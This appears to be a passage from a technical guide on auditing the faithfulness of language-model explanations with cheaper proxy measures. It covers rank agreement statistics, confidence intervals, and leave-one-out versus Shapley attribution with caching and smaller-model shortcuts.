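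An auditor who plans to investigate only the least faithful models needs bottom-k overlap, the share of the k worst models on the reference measure that are also among the k worst on the proxy. XCOMET's bottom three included two of the experts' bottom three but missed the system that the experts rated lowest. The overlap expected by chance is k/n, or 20% in this case. A proxy can miss the worst system even when tau is high.

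To choose individual answers for review, the auditor needs to know the proxy's precision and recall. Suppose the reference measure would flag 50 of a model's 1,000 answers as suspicious, and the proxy flags 100, including 30 of those 50. The proxy's precision is 30%, so reviewers spend most of their time on answers the reference measure would not flag. Its recall is 60%, so it misses 20 suspicious answers. The correlation between the two measures is a poor guide to either number. If their scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.70, the lowest 5% of answers on the proxy include only about 40% of the lowest 5% on the reference measure.

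Pass-or-fail proxies produce many ties. *Ties Matter* (2023) treats a tie as a third possible result for each pair, and reports precision and recall separately for ties and for ordered pairs. The separate scores help identify a proxy that rarely ranks one answer above another, even if it is usually right when it does.

### Model-specific error

As noted earlier, an error common to all of a model's answers can put models in the wrong order. To see how large it has to be, write model m's average proxy score as

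$$P_m=a+bR_m+d_m$$

where R is the model's average reference score, a and b are the same for all models, and d is an error specific to that model. For two models A and B,

$$P_A-P_B=b(R_A-R_B)+(d_A-d_B)$$

The constant a cancels out, and a positive b only scales the gap. If A has the higher reference score, the proxy keeps the order only when b(R_A − R_B) is larger than d_B − d_A.

Suppose A averages 0.50 on the reference measure and B averages 0.45. The proxy scores every answer from A 0.05 lower than the reference measure does, and every answer from B 0.03 higher. The proxy averages are then 0.45 for A and 0.48 for B, so B ranks higher. Here b is 1, the reference gap is 0.05 and the d's differ by 0.08.

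The output-level correlation in this example is a perfect 1 for each model. Pooling the answers from both models hardly helps, because the correlation is still 0.98 if the reference scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2. Scoring more answers doesn't help either. With 5,000 answers per model, the standard error of the difference between the proxy averages is 0.004, so B's lead of 0.03 looks conclusive.

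Real data on XCOMET show the same thing. Von Däniken and colleagues fitted a single rising curve to all the systems together to convert XCOMET scores into expected expert ratings. They then compared each system's average converted score with its actual average rating. The ratings are negative because experts deduct points for errors.

| System | Average expert rating | XCOMET, converted | Deviation |
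|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.100 | −2.920 | −0.820 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.305 | −2.800 | −0.494 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.785 | −3.812 | −0.027 |
| ONLINE-Y | −3.792 | −3.479 | +0.313 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.433 | −4.907 | +0.526 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.574 | −4.578 | +1.996 |

The experts preferred Lan-BridgeMT to GPT4-5shot by 0.205 points, but XCOMET underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.326 points more than it did GPT4-5shot, so the two swapped places at the top. The experts ranked NLLB-Greedy last, while XCOMET ranked it twelfth. ONLINE-A lost two places even though its XCOMET score was almost exactly right, because XCOMET overrated two close rivals. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a model will keep its rank just by looking at the proxy's error on that model.

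Von Däniken and colleagues use the range of these deviations, 2.8 points, to measure how unequally a metric treats different systems. This range probably overstates the threat to the ranking. XCOMET scores the best systems too low and the worst too high, which mostly amounts to a slope b below 1. A straight line through the 15 systems has a slope of about 0.48, and the deviations from that line, the d's in the formula, span only about 0.87 points. Some of that span is probably sampling error, since random halves of a single system's ratings gave ranges of up to 0.68, but the rest was enough to reverse ten pairs of systems.

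An auditor can estimate the d's in the same way, by plotting the models' average proxy scores against their average reference scores and fitting a line. If the distances from the line have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two d's has a standard deviation of about 0.042. Two models with identical reference scores could easily differ by 0.08 on the proxy, so smaller proxy gaps are weak evidence about the order. The auditor could correct for d directly by running the reference measure on a subsample of each audited model's answers.

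A proxy can introduce model-specific error even when it applies the same rule to every model. Suppose the reference measure gives scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the proxy turns these into 0, 0.8 and 1. The order of individual answers doesn't change, but the order of models can. If model A's answers all score 0.5, its average is 0.50 on the reference measure and 0.80 on the proxy. If model B scores 1 on 60% of its answers and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.60 on both. The proxy therefore ranks A above B, while the reference measure ranks B above A. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) found a general version of this problem in language models that grade other models. Knowing that a grader behaves the same way towards every model is enough to determine the ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more.

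Proxies can also share their errors. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 automatic judges on 500 answers from each of 63 models and compared the judges' rankings with one from human votes. The more a judge's bias varied between models, the less its ranking tended to agree with the human one (correlation −0.56). Many of the biases were common to most judges. For example, one version of GPT-4 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Agreement between two proxies therefore doesn't rule out model-specific error in either.

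The error may also grow after validation. University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a feedback loop that starts when developers build a validated judge into their own systems. The validation covered only the systems available at the time. If a developer trained a model to produce explanations that score well on a faithfulness proxy, that model's d would probably rise, and the old validation would not show the increase.

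### Random error

Random error mostly harms the ranking of individual answers. Suppose a proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score but has no model-specific error. If the reference scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the output-level correlation is only 0.37, which is too low to pick out suspicious answers reliably. But averaging over 5,000 answers per model reduces the noise in each average to 0.5/√5,000, or 0.007, and the noise in the difference between two models' averages is then 0.01. A reference gap of 0.05 is five times that noise, so the proxy will almost certainly rank the two models correctly. With 200 answers per model, it would rank them correctly only about 84% of the time.

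Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both patterns in one experiment. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. The table shows results for three of these judges. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual verdicts, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Tau measures how closely each judge's ranking of nine chatbots matches the human ranking.

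| Judge | Kappa, single verdicts | Tau, nine chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Flash-Lite often disagreed with the voters about single answers but ranked the chatbots almost as they did. Opus 5.5 agreed with the voters only slightly less often, but its ranking was clearly worse, partly because it favoured some companies' models. For example, the voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, and Opus 5.5 placed it fourth. Collecting more verdicts didn't fix such errors. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the voters' preference for 8 of 23 pairs, while Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair for all but one. The voters' preferences may not be correct, but they are the reference a proxy has to match here.

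Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated a metric's error on pairs of systems into bias (which would remain with unlimited outputs), the metric's own sampling variance, and noise in the human ratings. BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network, ordered 10.2% of pairs of translation systems differently from the human ratings, and bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of that. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, had an error of 29.6% on summarisation systems, of which 29.4 points were bias, even though there were only 100 summaries per system. If faithfulness proxies behave similarly, auditors should worry more about model-specific error than about sample size.

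### Intervals when there are few models

The number of models limits how precisely an auditor can measure model-level agreement, however many answers each model gives. For a correlation r over n models, Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval of tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)). With r = 0.70 and 12 models, arctanh(r) is 0.867 and the margin is 0.653. The interval runs from 0.21 to 0.91, so the proxy could be nearly useless or very good. With 50 models and the same correlation, the interval would still run from 0.52 to 0.82.

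These figures are for Pearson's correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) give adjustments for the other statistics in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. A Spearman's rho of 0.70 over 12 models has a slightly wider interval of 0.14 to 0.92. Deutsch and colleagues also warn that the method assumes scores are normally distributed, which theirs were not.

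With very few models, a proxy can easily reproduce the ranking by chance. Three models form three pairs, so without ties tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and a random ranking has a one in six chance of scoring 1. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports system-level taus for each task that are all 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, as three systems would produce. The paper treats the many perfect scores as evidence that automatic metrics rank systems reliably, but these values suggest that there were too few systems to tell.

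Resampling, or bootstrapping, avoids the normality assumption. The auditor draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then uses both measures' scores on the drawn questions to recalculate every model's averages and the agreement between the two rankings. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the agreement values form the interval.

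This interval allows for new questions but not new models. It suits an audit poorly, because an auditor who already had reference scores for every model would not need a proxy. Allowing for new models requires resampling the models as well. Deutsch and colleagues tested both approaches on three summarisation datasets by computing 95% intervals from half the data and checking how often they contained the correlation in the other half, which had different systems and texts. Intervals from resampling only the texts contained it 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% for intervals from resampling both texts and systems.

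The better intervals are very wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, the interval for tau over 16 summarisation systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The metric might therefore rank between 9% and 54% of the pairs of systems differently from human raters.

Auditors can narrow the interval a little without running the reference measure on more answers. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calculated the automatic scores on the whole test set, not just the part that people had rated, and got more precise estimates of the correlation. A faithfulness proxy can likewise be run on thousands of answers and the reference measure on a few hundred. The output-level comparison still has to use the answers that both measures scored.

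### Near-ties and the noise ceiling

Overall agreement depends heavily on which models the auditor includes. If some are very good and others very bad, many pairs are easy to rank, and a proxy can score well on those while failing on the close pairs that matter most. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested this by calculating tau only for pairs of chatbots with similar human ratings. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so the human ratings still separated the two chatbots in each remaining pair. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when they kept only pairs within roughly 40 rating points. An auditor can check for this effect by reporting agreement separately for pairs with large and small gaps on the reference measure.

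Pairs that even the reference measure can't separate need different treatment, because a proxy that orders them the other way has not clearly made a mistake. Soft pairwise accuracy, which *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced, gives partial credit:

$$\mathrm{SPA}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-|p_{ij}-q_{ij}|\bigr)$$

Here p is the one-sided p-value for the claim that model i beats model j on the reference measure, and q is the same for the proxy. If p is 0.45 and q is 0.55, the measures give weak evidence for opposite rankings, and the pair still scores 0.90. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.98, they give strong evidence for opposite rankings, and the pair scores 0.04. In the paper, this score was more stable than plain pairwise accuracy when there were fewer systems or ratings. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), WMT, the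 main annual machine translation competition, made it the official system-level statistic in 2024.

Random error in the reference measure also limits how closely any proxy can appear to match it. CC-SHAP, for instance, samples coalitions at random, so two runs on the same answer give different scores. The agreement between two runs is the noise ceiling. If CC-SHAP's output-level correlation with its own rerun were 0.64, a proxy that reached 0.60 would match CC-SHAP almost as well as a second run does. A proxy with no random error of its own could reach at most √0.64, or 0.80, because only the CC-SHAP scores would then contain noise. The auditor can find the ceiling by rerunning the reference measure on a few hundred saved answers.

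A high ceiling doesn't make the measure valid. In the chatbot experiment, Han and Kim had each judge repeat 500 comparisons twice more. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every comparison, even though its agreement with the voters was low.

Rerunning the measure on the same answers doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If the gap of 0.02 between the top two models on e-SNLI were real, a single run of CC-SHAP on 100 answers per model would rank the better model first about 76% of the time, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 per answer. Two runs on different questions would produce the same order only 64% of the time. To estimate this second ceiling, the auditor can split the questions into random halves and compare the reference measure's rankings on each half, although the smaller samples will make agreement look lower than it would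 be with all the questions.

A proxy can sometimes rank close pairs of models more accurately than the reference measure. In the same example, suppose a proxy's model-specific errors shrank the gap from 0.02 to 0.01. If it scored 5,000 answers from each model and its scores had the same spread, it would still rank the two correctly 99% of the time. Wei and Jia estimated that BERTScore was about as accurate for ranking translation systems as 600 human judgements per system. They also recount a case at WMT where the human evaluation of two systems contradicted most of the automatic metrics. When the organisers repeated the human evaluation, the new results supported the metrics.

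## Removing one input at a time instead of computing Shapley values

For a reference measure built on Shapley values, such as CC-SHAP, the simplest proxy replaces the Shapley values with leave-one-out (LOO) scores and keeps the rest of the calculation. This saves about half the runs or more, but it doesn't show what the model does when two or more parts of the prompt are missing.

The Shapley value gives equal weight to coalitions of every size, from the empty prompt to the prompt that lacks only the part in question. With 100 tokens there are 100 sizes, so each has a weight of 1/100. Leave-one-out (LOO) uses only the largest size. How much this matters depends on whether the parts change one another's effects.

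### When the two methods agree

If the effects of the parts simply add up, LOO loses nothing. In that case the output is

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{j\in S}a_j$$

Adding part i changes the output by a_i whatever else is in the prompt, so LOO and the Shapley value both equal a_i.

Most outputs also contain joint effects. For a group T of parts, let Δ(T) be what the group contributes beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups within it. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi dividend. Both scores for part i are sums over the groups that contain it:

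$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\Delta(T),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

Leave-one-out (LOO) gives each input in a group the whole joint effect, while the Shapley value divides that effect equally among them. In the penguin prompt, "penguins" and "fly" have a joint effect of 0.42, so each scores 0.21 higher under LOO than under the Shapley value.

### Redundant parts and parts that need each other

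Leave-one-out and Shapley scores differ most when two sentences, A and B, either duplicate each other or are each useless without the other. The table gives the model's output for each combination of the two sentences.

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | LOO for A and B | Shapley for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
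| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When either sentence, A or B, is enough for the model to answer, leave-one-out (LOO) gives both a score of 0, because removing one still leaves the other. A's Shapley value is 0.5, the average of what it adds to the empty prompt (1) and what it adds to B (0). When the model needs both sentences, it can't answer if either one is removed, so LOO gives each a score of 1. A's Shapley value is still 0.5, because A adds 0 to the empty prompt and 1 to B.

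CC-SHAP's normalising step doesn't fix either failure. Suppose two sentences have a joint effect of 1 but no effect alone, and a third has a separate effect of 0.7. The third ranks last under LOO (0.7 against 1 for each of the others) and first under the Shapley value (0.7 against 0.5). Redundancy is the worse failure, because LOO gives duplicated evidence a score of zero, so even a sentence with an effect of 0.01 outranks it.

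### What redundancy could do to a self-consistency score

The next two cases use invented numbers. In the first, a prompt contains two sentences that both say penguins are flightless, a request to be brief, and a remark about a zoo. For simplicity, the explanation is a single token. Either penguin sentence alone is enough to raise the probability of the answer by 0.50 and that of the explanation by 0.30. The request raises them by 0.04 and 0.01, and the remark by 0.01 and 0.04.

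The Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01) for the answer and (0.15, 0.15, 0.01, 0.04) for the explanation, and their cosine similarity is 0.99. The LOO scores are (0, 0, 0.04, 0.01) and (0, 0, 0.01, 0.04), with a similarity of 0.47. The model based its answer and its explanation on the same evidence, but the LOO version of the score depends entirely on the third and fourth sentences, which hardly mattered.

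Suppose a second model uses only the first of the two duplicate sentences and is otherwise identical. The effects of its inputs add up, so it scores 0.99 under both methods. The Shapley version would rate the two models equally faithful, while the LOO version would make the first model look much less faithful, which is a model-specific error.

LOO could also hide an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the user hints at the answer twice, and having either hint or both raises the answer's probability by 0.50. The explanation depends only on a third sentence, which raises the explanation's probability by 0.30 and the answer's by 0.04. Under LOO, both hints score zero, so only the third sentence counts and the similarity is 1. With Shapley values it is 0.11. This is arguably the worse error for an auditor, because nobody reviews an answer with a perfect score.

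### Evidence from words, documents, sentences and agents

Four recent studies compare leave-one-out (LOO) with Shapley values as ways to rank words, retrieved documents, sentences and AI agents. None of them ranks whole models, so they can show whether LOO changes the order of the parts, but we can only infer whether it would change the outcome of an audit.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) provides the most direct test of redundancy. "System 1" models are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass and write no text. Delaunay gave them routine medical notes containing code words such as "saffron", with a rule that certain code words make the case an emergency. When a model follows the rule, the code words should have the highest attributions. The table shows what share of the words with the highest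 attributions were code words, pooled over six models.

| Rule | LOO | LIME | Shapley, up to 512 coalitions | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

LOO missed about a third of the redundant code words. When the rule required both words, it did as well as the Shapley estimate, as expected from the arithmetic. LOO scores both words too high in that case, but it still ranks them at the top. LIME gives more weight to prompts close to the original, so it probably shares some of LOO's weakness. The two redundancy rows come from only 27 different notes, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample.

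The gap was smaller on more ordinary text. Delaunay used 60 examples from e-SNLI and 40 synthetic emergency-room notes, and estimated Shapley values both for the probability and for its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keep changing when the probability is close to 1. Both versions beat LOO on three faithfulness tests that remove the top-ranked words and measure how far the prediction falls. On one of these tests, however, LOO's improvement over a random order was 76% to 95% as large as the Shapley estimate's for one 0.8-billion-parameter model. The tests also favour Shapley values somewhat, because they remove several words at once, while LOO removes only one at a time. When Delaunay instead added words back to an empty prompt, LOO did slightly better than the Shapley estimates on e-SNLI.

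One of the emergency-room notes shows redundancy without any planted rule. It describes a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech, and a model rated the case an emergency with probability 0.987. Removing any single word lowered that probability by less than 0.01. LOO's top five words included "glasses", from a remark that the patient wears them for reading. The Shapley estimate's top five included "slurred", "sudden" and "droop".

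Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared LOO and Shapley rankings of AI agents in teams of four to six, based on each agent's effect on the team's success rate at tasks such as programming. The teams were small enough to compute exact Shapley values. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.82 when they removed each agent, 0.77 when they improved its prompt, and 0.70 when a language model only estimated the effect of removing it. For replacing the agent's underlying model, the paper gives an average of 0.63 in one place and 0.66 in another. In a team of five, for example, the correlation is 0.80 when two separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places.

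As with the medical notes, redundancy made removal a worse proxy for Shapley values. On a set of office tasks, two of the agents had identical jobs, and the correlation between removal scores and Shapley values was only 0.50 and 0.10 in the two team structures without a coordinator. The second agent added nothing to the full team, although it was useful in smaller ones.

LOO can also look better than it is when one part is indispensable. Some teams had such an agent, for example the only one able to write code, and both methods ranked it highly. When Lu and colleagues kept that agent in every coalition and compared the two methods' rankings of the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average. A prompt with one decisive word could have the same effect, so an auditor who checks LOO on short, simple questions may get too favourable a result.

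The disagreements made little practical difference in Lu and colleagues' experiments. They changed the agents one after another in ranked order and averaged the team's success rate over all the steps. LOO's order scored 0.004 lower than the Shapley order, and a typical score was 0.38. The scores are close partly because the average includes the original team and the team with every agent changed, which are the same for any ranking. But in further tests with other models, the two methods agreed on the top agent in 39 of 47 settings. Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as LOO. LOO therefore looks adequate for finding the most important part, but CC-SHAP is more demanding because it compares whole patterns of contributions.

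### Sampling fewer coalitions

An auditor who finds LOO too crude can estimate Shapley values from a small sample of coalitions, but the estimate can be worse than LOO. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, compared the two for choosing which sentences of a long context to keep. They estimated Shapley values by adding the sentences one at a time in random orders. With fewer than about 400 orderings, LOO kept more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant.

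LOO still failed on duplicates, giving repeated supporting sentences scores near zero while their Shapley values stayed positive. The outputs came from a small neural network, not a language model. LOO's lead at small budgets is more striking because Chen and colleagues had trained the network so that its Shapley values would put relevant sentences first.

The 400 orderings may also have been unnecessary. Chen and colleagues say their multi-hop tasks usually have around ten sentences. Ten sentences form only 1,024 coalitions, so evaluating each coalition once and saving the result could have given the exact Shapley values in fewer runs than the 4,000 steps that 400 orderings take. The same applies to an audit in which the prompt divides into ten parts or fewer.

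In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) plotted agreement with exact Shapley values against the number of tokens each method used, which is a good way to choose a proxy. They ranked six documents per question by their contribution to a search engine's answer. In their method, a language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents on a key point is the score of its best document, so computing the Shapley values takes only simple arithmetic. If two documents score 0.9 and 0.6 on a point, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better one gets the remaining 0.3, so their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. Removing one document at a time (LOO) would give 0.3 and 0.

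KernelSHAP, the sampling method based on Lundberg and Lee's regression, needed seven to nine times as many tokens as MaxShapley on two datasets, and four times as many on a third, to reach the same Kendall's tau with the exact ranking. Patel and colleagues also report that MaxShapley beat leave-one-out on all three. But MaxShapley would be a poor choice for a faithfulness audit because it never reruns the search model without a document. It measures whether the document supports the answer, not whether the model used it, so a document that the model ignored could still get full credit.

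Delaunay compared word attributions from small samples of coalitions with those from a run of 1,024. For KernelSHAP on two types of question, the Spearman correlations with the longer run's word rankings were 0.67 and 0.63 with 128 coalitions, 0.79 and 0.72 with 256, and 0.84 and 0.81 with 512. The log-odds version reached 0.86 and 0.81 with 512. These figures come from ten inputs and one model, and the longer run was also an estimate. Still, CC-SHAP draws 201 coalitions for a 100-token prompt, so its Shapley values may be about as rough as those from the small samples.

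Pairing each random ordering with its reverse gives better estimates from a small sample. Every other part comes before part i in exactly one of the two orderings, so part i receives half of its joint effect with each other part. If no joint effect involves more than two parts, a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, which takes 200 runs for a 100-token prompt. The result is not exact for three interchangeable sentences, because the sentence in the middle of the ordering scores 0 and the other two score 0.5, when all three should score 1/3. Such cases need more pairs of orderings.

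### Finding the smallest budget that keeps the order

Sampling error affects the order of words and also lowers the cosine similarity between the answer's attributions and the explanation's, because the errors in the two point in unrelated directions. Averaging over more answers doesn't remove this reduction. If the squared length of each error vector is 25% of that of the corresponding true vector, a true similarity of 0.90 becomes about 0.72. At 50%, it becomes about 0.60. A model whose outputs depend only weakly on the prompt may have larger relative errors and so look less consistent than it is.

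The auditor can estimate this loss by computing each attribution twice from separate samples. In the 25% case, two runs for the same answer have a similarity of about 0.80, and so do two runs for the same explanation. Dividing 0.72 by the geometric mean of these two similarities recovers 0.90. The correction requires different random coalitions for the answer and the explanation, and it becomes unreliable when the similarity between two runs is very low.

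Theory offers little help with choosing the number of coalitions. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the number of orderings M that preserves the top K parts with probability at least 1 − δ. When the outputs come directly from the model under study, it reduces to

$$M\ge\frac{8B^2\ln(2n/\delta)}{g^2}$$

Here n is the number of parts, the output lies between 0 and B, and g is the gap between the Shapley values of the parts ranked K and K + 1. For 100 tokens, a probability as the output, a gap of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 26,500 orderings, or nearly 2.7 million runs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and most prompts need far fewer. Halving the gap quadruples the bound, which shows why a full ranking of words takes so many runs.

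A small trial is more useful. For each of perhaps 20 answers per model, the auditor draws 2,048 random coalitions and splits them in half. The first 128 coalitions in each half give two independent sets of scores, and the first 256, 512 and 1,024 give further pairs without more runs. Both halves use the same answers, so any disagreement between them comes from the sampling. At CC-SHAP's speed on 100-token prompts, the trial would take roughly 14 hours per model.

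The auditor then picks the smallest budget at which the two halves agree on the order the audit needs and doubling the budget doesn't change that order. An audit that ranks models needs only the order of their average scores, so continuing until the order of every word settles would waste most of the computation.

### Choosing between LOO and sampling

One additional run, on the empty prompt, gives a first warning that LOO may be unsafe. The auditor compares the sum of the LOO scores with the total effect of the prompt, v(N) − v(∅). A sum well below the total suggests redundancy, as with the two duplicate sentences, where the sum is 0 and the total is 1. A sum well above the total suggests parts that work only in combination, as in the penguin prompt. But the two problems can cancel out. A prompt with one redundant pair and one pair that works only in combination has a sum and a total of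 2, even though all four scores are wrong.

Removing parts in pairs catches cases like this. If removing two parts together lowers the output by more than the sum of their LOO scores, they are at least partly redundant. Ten sentences form 45 pairs, which is few enough to test, but 100 words form 4,950. In a long prompt, the auditor can test pairs of whole sentences, starting with those that have similar meanings.

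The pair test has a blind spot when three or more parts are interchangeable, because removing two of them leaves a third that is still enough. Delaunay tried pair removal on the five top-ranked words of each note. It identified the redundancy in 79% of cases with two interchangeable code words but in only 20% with three. If the auditor suspects further copies, it is better to remove them all at once, or to test two parts, a and b, in an otherwise empty prompt:

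$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)$$

A negative result means the parts are redundant, and a positive one means they depend on each other. The test takes four runs, and its sign was right in 98% to 100% of Delaunay's cases. But Delaunay had planted those pairs, so the test may do worse when the auditor has to guess which parts to check.

For prompts with ten parts or fewer, the auditor should compute exact Shapley values. For longer prompts, the auditor should first run these redundancy checks on about 50 answers from every model in the audit. LOO is a reasonable proxy if redundancy is rare in every model and if LOO and a well-sampled Shapley estimate rank a few trial models the same way. If redundancy is common, or clearly more common in some models than in others, the auditor should sample coalitions at the smallest stable budget. The auditor must use the same method for every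 model, because using LOO for some and Shapley values for the rest would introduce a model-specific error.

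## Making leave-one-out cheaper with caching and smaller models

Scoring a document of 100 sentences with leave-one-out (LOO) takes 100 runs, each over nearly the whole document. On a very large model, this can take far more compute than generating the answer did. An auditor can avoid some of the repeated work without changing the scores. Replacing the target with a smaller model saves much more compute, but it's also the shortcut most likely to change how models rank.

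### The shortcuts in AttriBoT

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined four shortcuts for models that answer questions about a document. They start from a response R that the target model has already written. With Q for the question and C for the document, the LOO score of part i is

$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

The leave-one-out score for part i of the input is how much the log-probability of the whole response falls when that part is removed. The response stays fixed, so each run only processes existing text, which is faster than generating a new response.

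Caching lets leave-one-out (LOO) reuse computation from the full run. A language model reads from left to right, so what it computes at one position doesn't depend on later positions. If sentence 60 is removed, the computation for the first 59 sentences is the same as in the full run and can be reused. With n sentences, the run without sentence i only has to process the n − i sentences after it. All the runs together process n(n − 1)/2 sentences instead of n(n − 1), which is half as many. The scores are the same apart from rounding errors. In practice, caching made LOO about 1.6 times faster.

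The saving would be smaller for a self-consistency score with a long explanation, because the explanation comes after the question and the model has to process it again in every run. With a 100-token question and a 200-token explanation, caching saves about 17% of the tokens. Caching also saves little for methods that sample random coalitions, because a random coalition usually lacks some token near the start.

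AttriBoT can also score whole paragraphs first by removing each one in turn. It then joins the highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter document and runs LOO on its sentences. This should find the important sentences if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' LOO scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B.

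A third option is to compute the scores on a smaller model from the same family. This proxy model reads the target's response instead of writing its own, so it only needs to react to missing text in a similar way to the target. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter target, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88.

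Finally, AttriBoT can use the proxy model to rank all the parts, discard most of them, and run LOO with the target model on a document made up of the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten included 85% of the parts that had outlying scores on the target.

### What each shortcut costs

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel estimate that a model with P parameters needs about 2PT arithmetic operations to process T tokens. The table applies their formulas to a target with 70 billion parameters, a proxy with P′ = 8 billion, and a document of 100 sentences with 30 tokens each. The document is divided into paragraphs of H = 10 sentences, and AttriBoT keeps a share β = 0.2 of the paragraphs. When the target re-scores the proxy's choices, AttriBoT keeps a share α = 0.1 of the sentences.

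| Method | Operations | In this case | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | $2PTn(n-1)$ | 4.16 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Caching | $PTn(n-1)$ | 2.08 × 10¹⁶ | 2 |
| Paragraphs first | $2PTn\left[(\beta^2+\tfrac{1}{H})n-\beta-1\right]$ | 5.38 × 10¹⁵ | 7.7 |
| Proxy model only | $2P'Tn(n-1)$ | 4.75 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8 |
| Proxy, then target | $2PTn\left[(\alpha^2+\tfrac{P'}{P})n-\alpha-\tfrac{P'}{P}\right]$ | 5.13 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 |

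On hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, exact leave-one-out (LOO) would take about seven minutes per answer, and LOO on the proxy model would take 48 seconds. When shortcuts are compatible, their reductions in computation multiply. For example, removing paragraphs first, on a 1-billion-parameter proxy, would take 541 times fewer operations than exact LOO on the target model.

In this example, removing paragraphs first on the target model itself gives almost as much speedup as switching to the 8-billion-parameter proxy. Adding caching makes the speedup about 15-fold. An auditor for whom that is enough doesn't need a proxy model.

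### How closely AttriBoT matches exact LOO

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel judged a shortcut's accuracy by whether it found the parts that mattered most to the target. They ran exact LOO on the target and used a statistical test to pick out the parts with unusually high scores. They then ranked all the parts by the shortcut's scores and calculated average precision. If the target has two such parts and the shortcut ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so the average precision is 0.75.

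They averaged this over about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The combined shortcuts were sometimes more than 300 times faster than exact LOO, and they matched the target's scores better than earlier attribution methods did. At that speed, scoring a response took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. The results were similar with Qwen 2.5 72B as the target, except that adding up the model's attention weights worked unusually well.

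This evaluation covers only the highest-scoring sentences. Average precision ignores the order of the parts that aren't outliers, and the outlier test flags only high scores, so it misses a sentence that made the response much less likely. The correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 could also depend heavily on a few decisive sentences. AttriBoT may still be accurate enough for a cosine similarity dominated by a few large shares, but nobody has shown that it preserves a ranking of models.

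HotpotQA has human labels for the sentences that support each answer, and AttriBoT's shortcuts stayed closer to those labels than to the target model's own LOO scores. At a 300-fold speedup, agreement with the labels fell by only 10%. The small model evidently finds the passage that contains the answer. That's useful for adding citations to an answer, but the result should worry auditors, who are most interested in cases where the target relied on something else.

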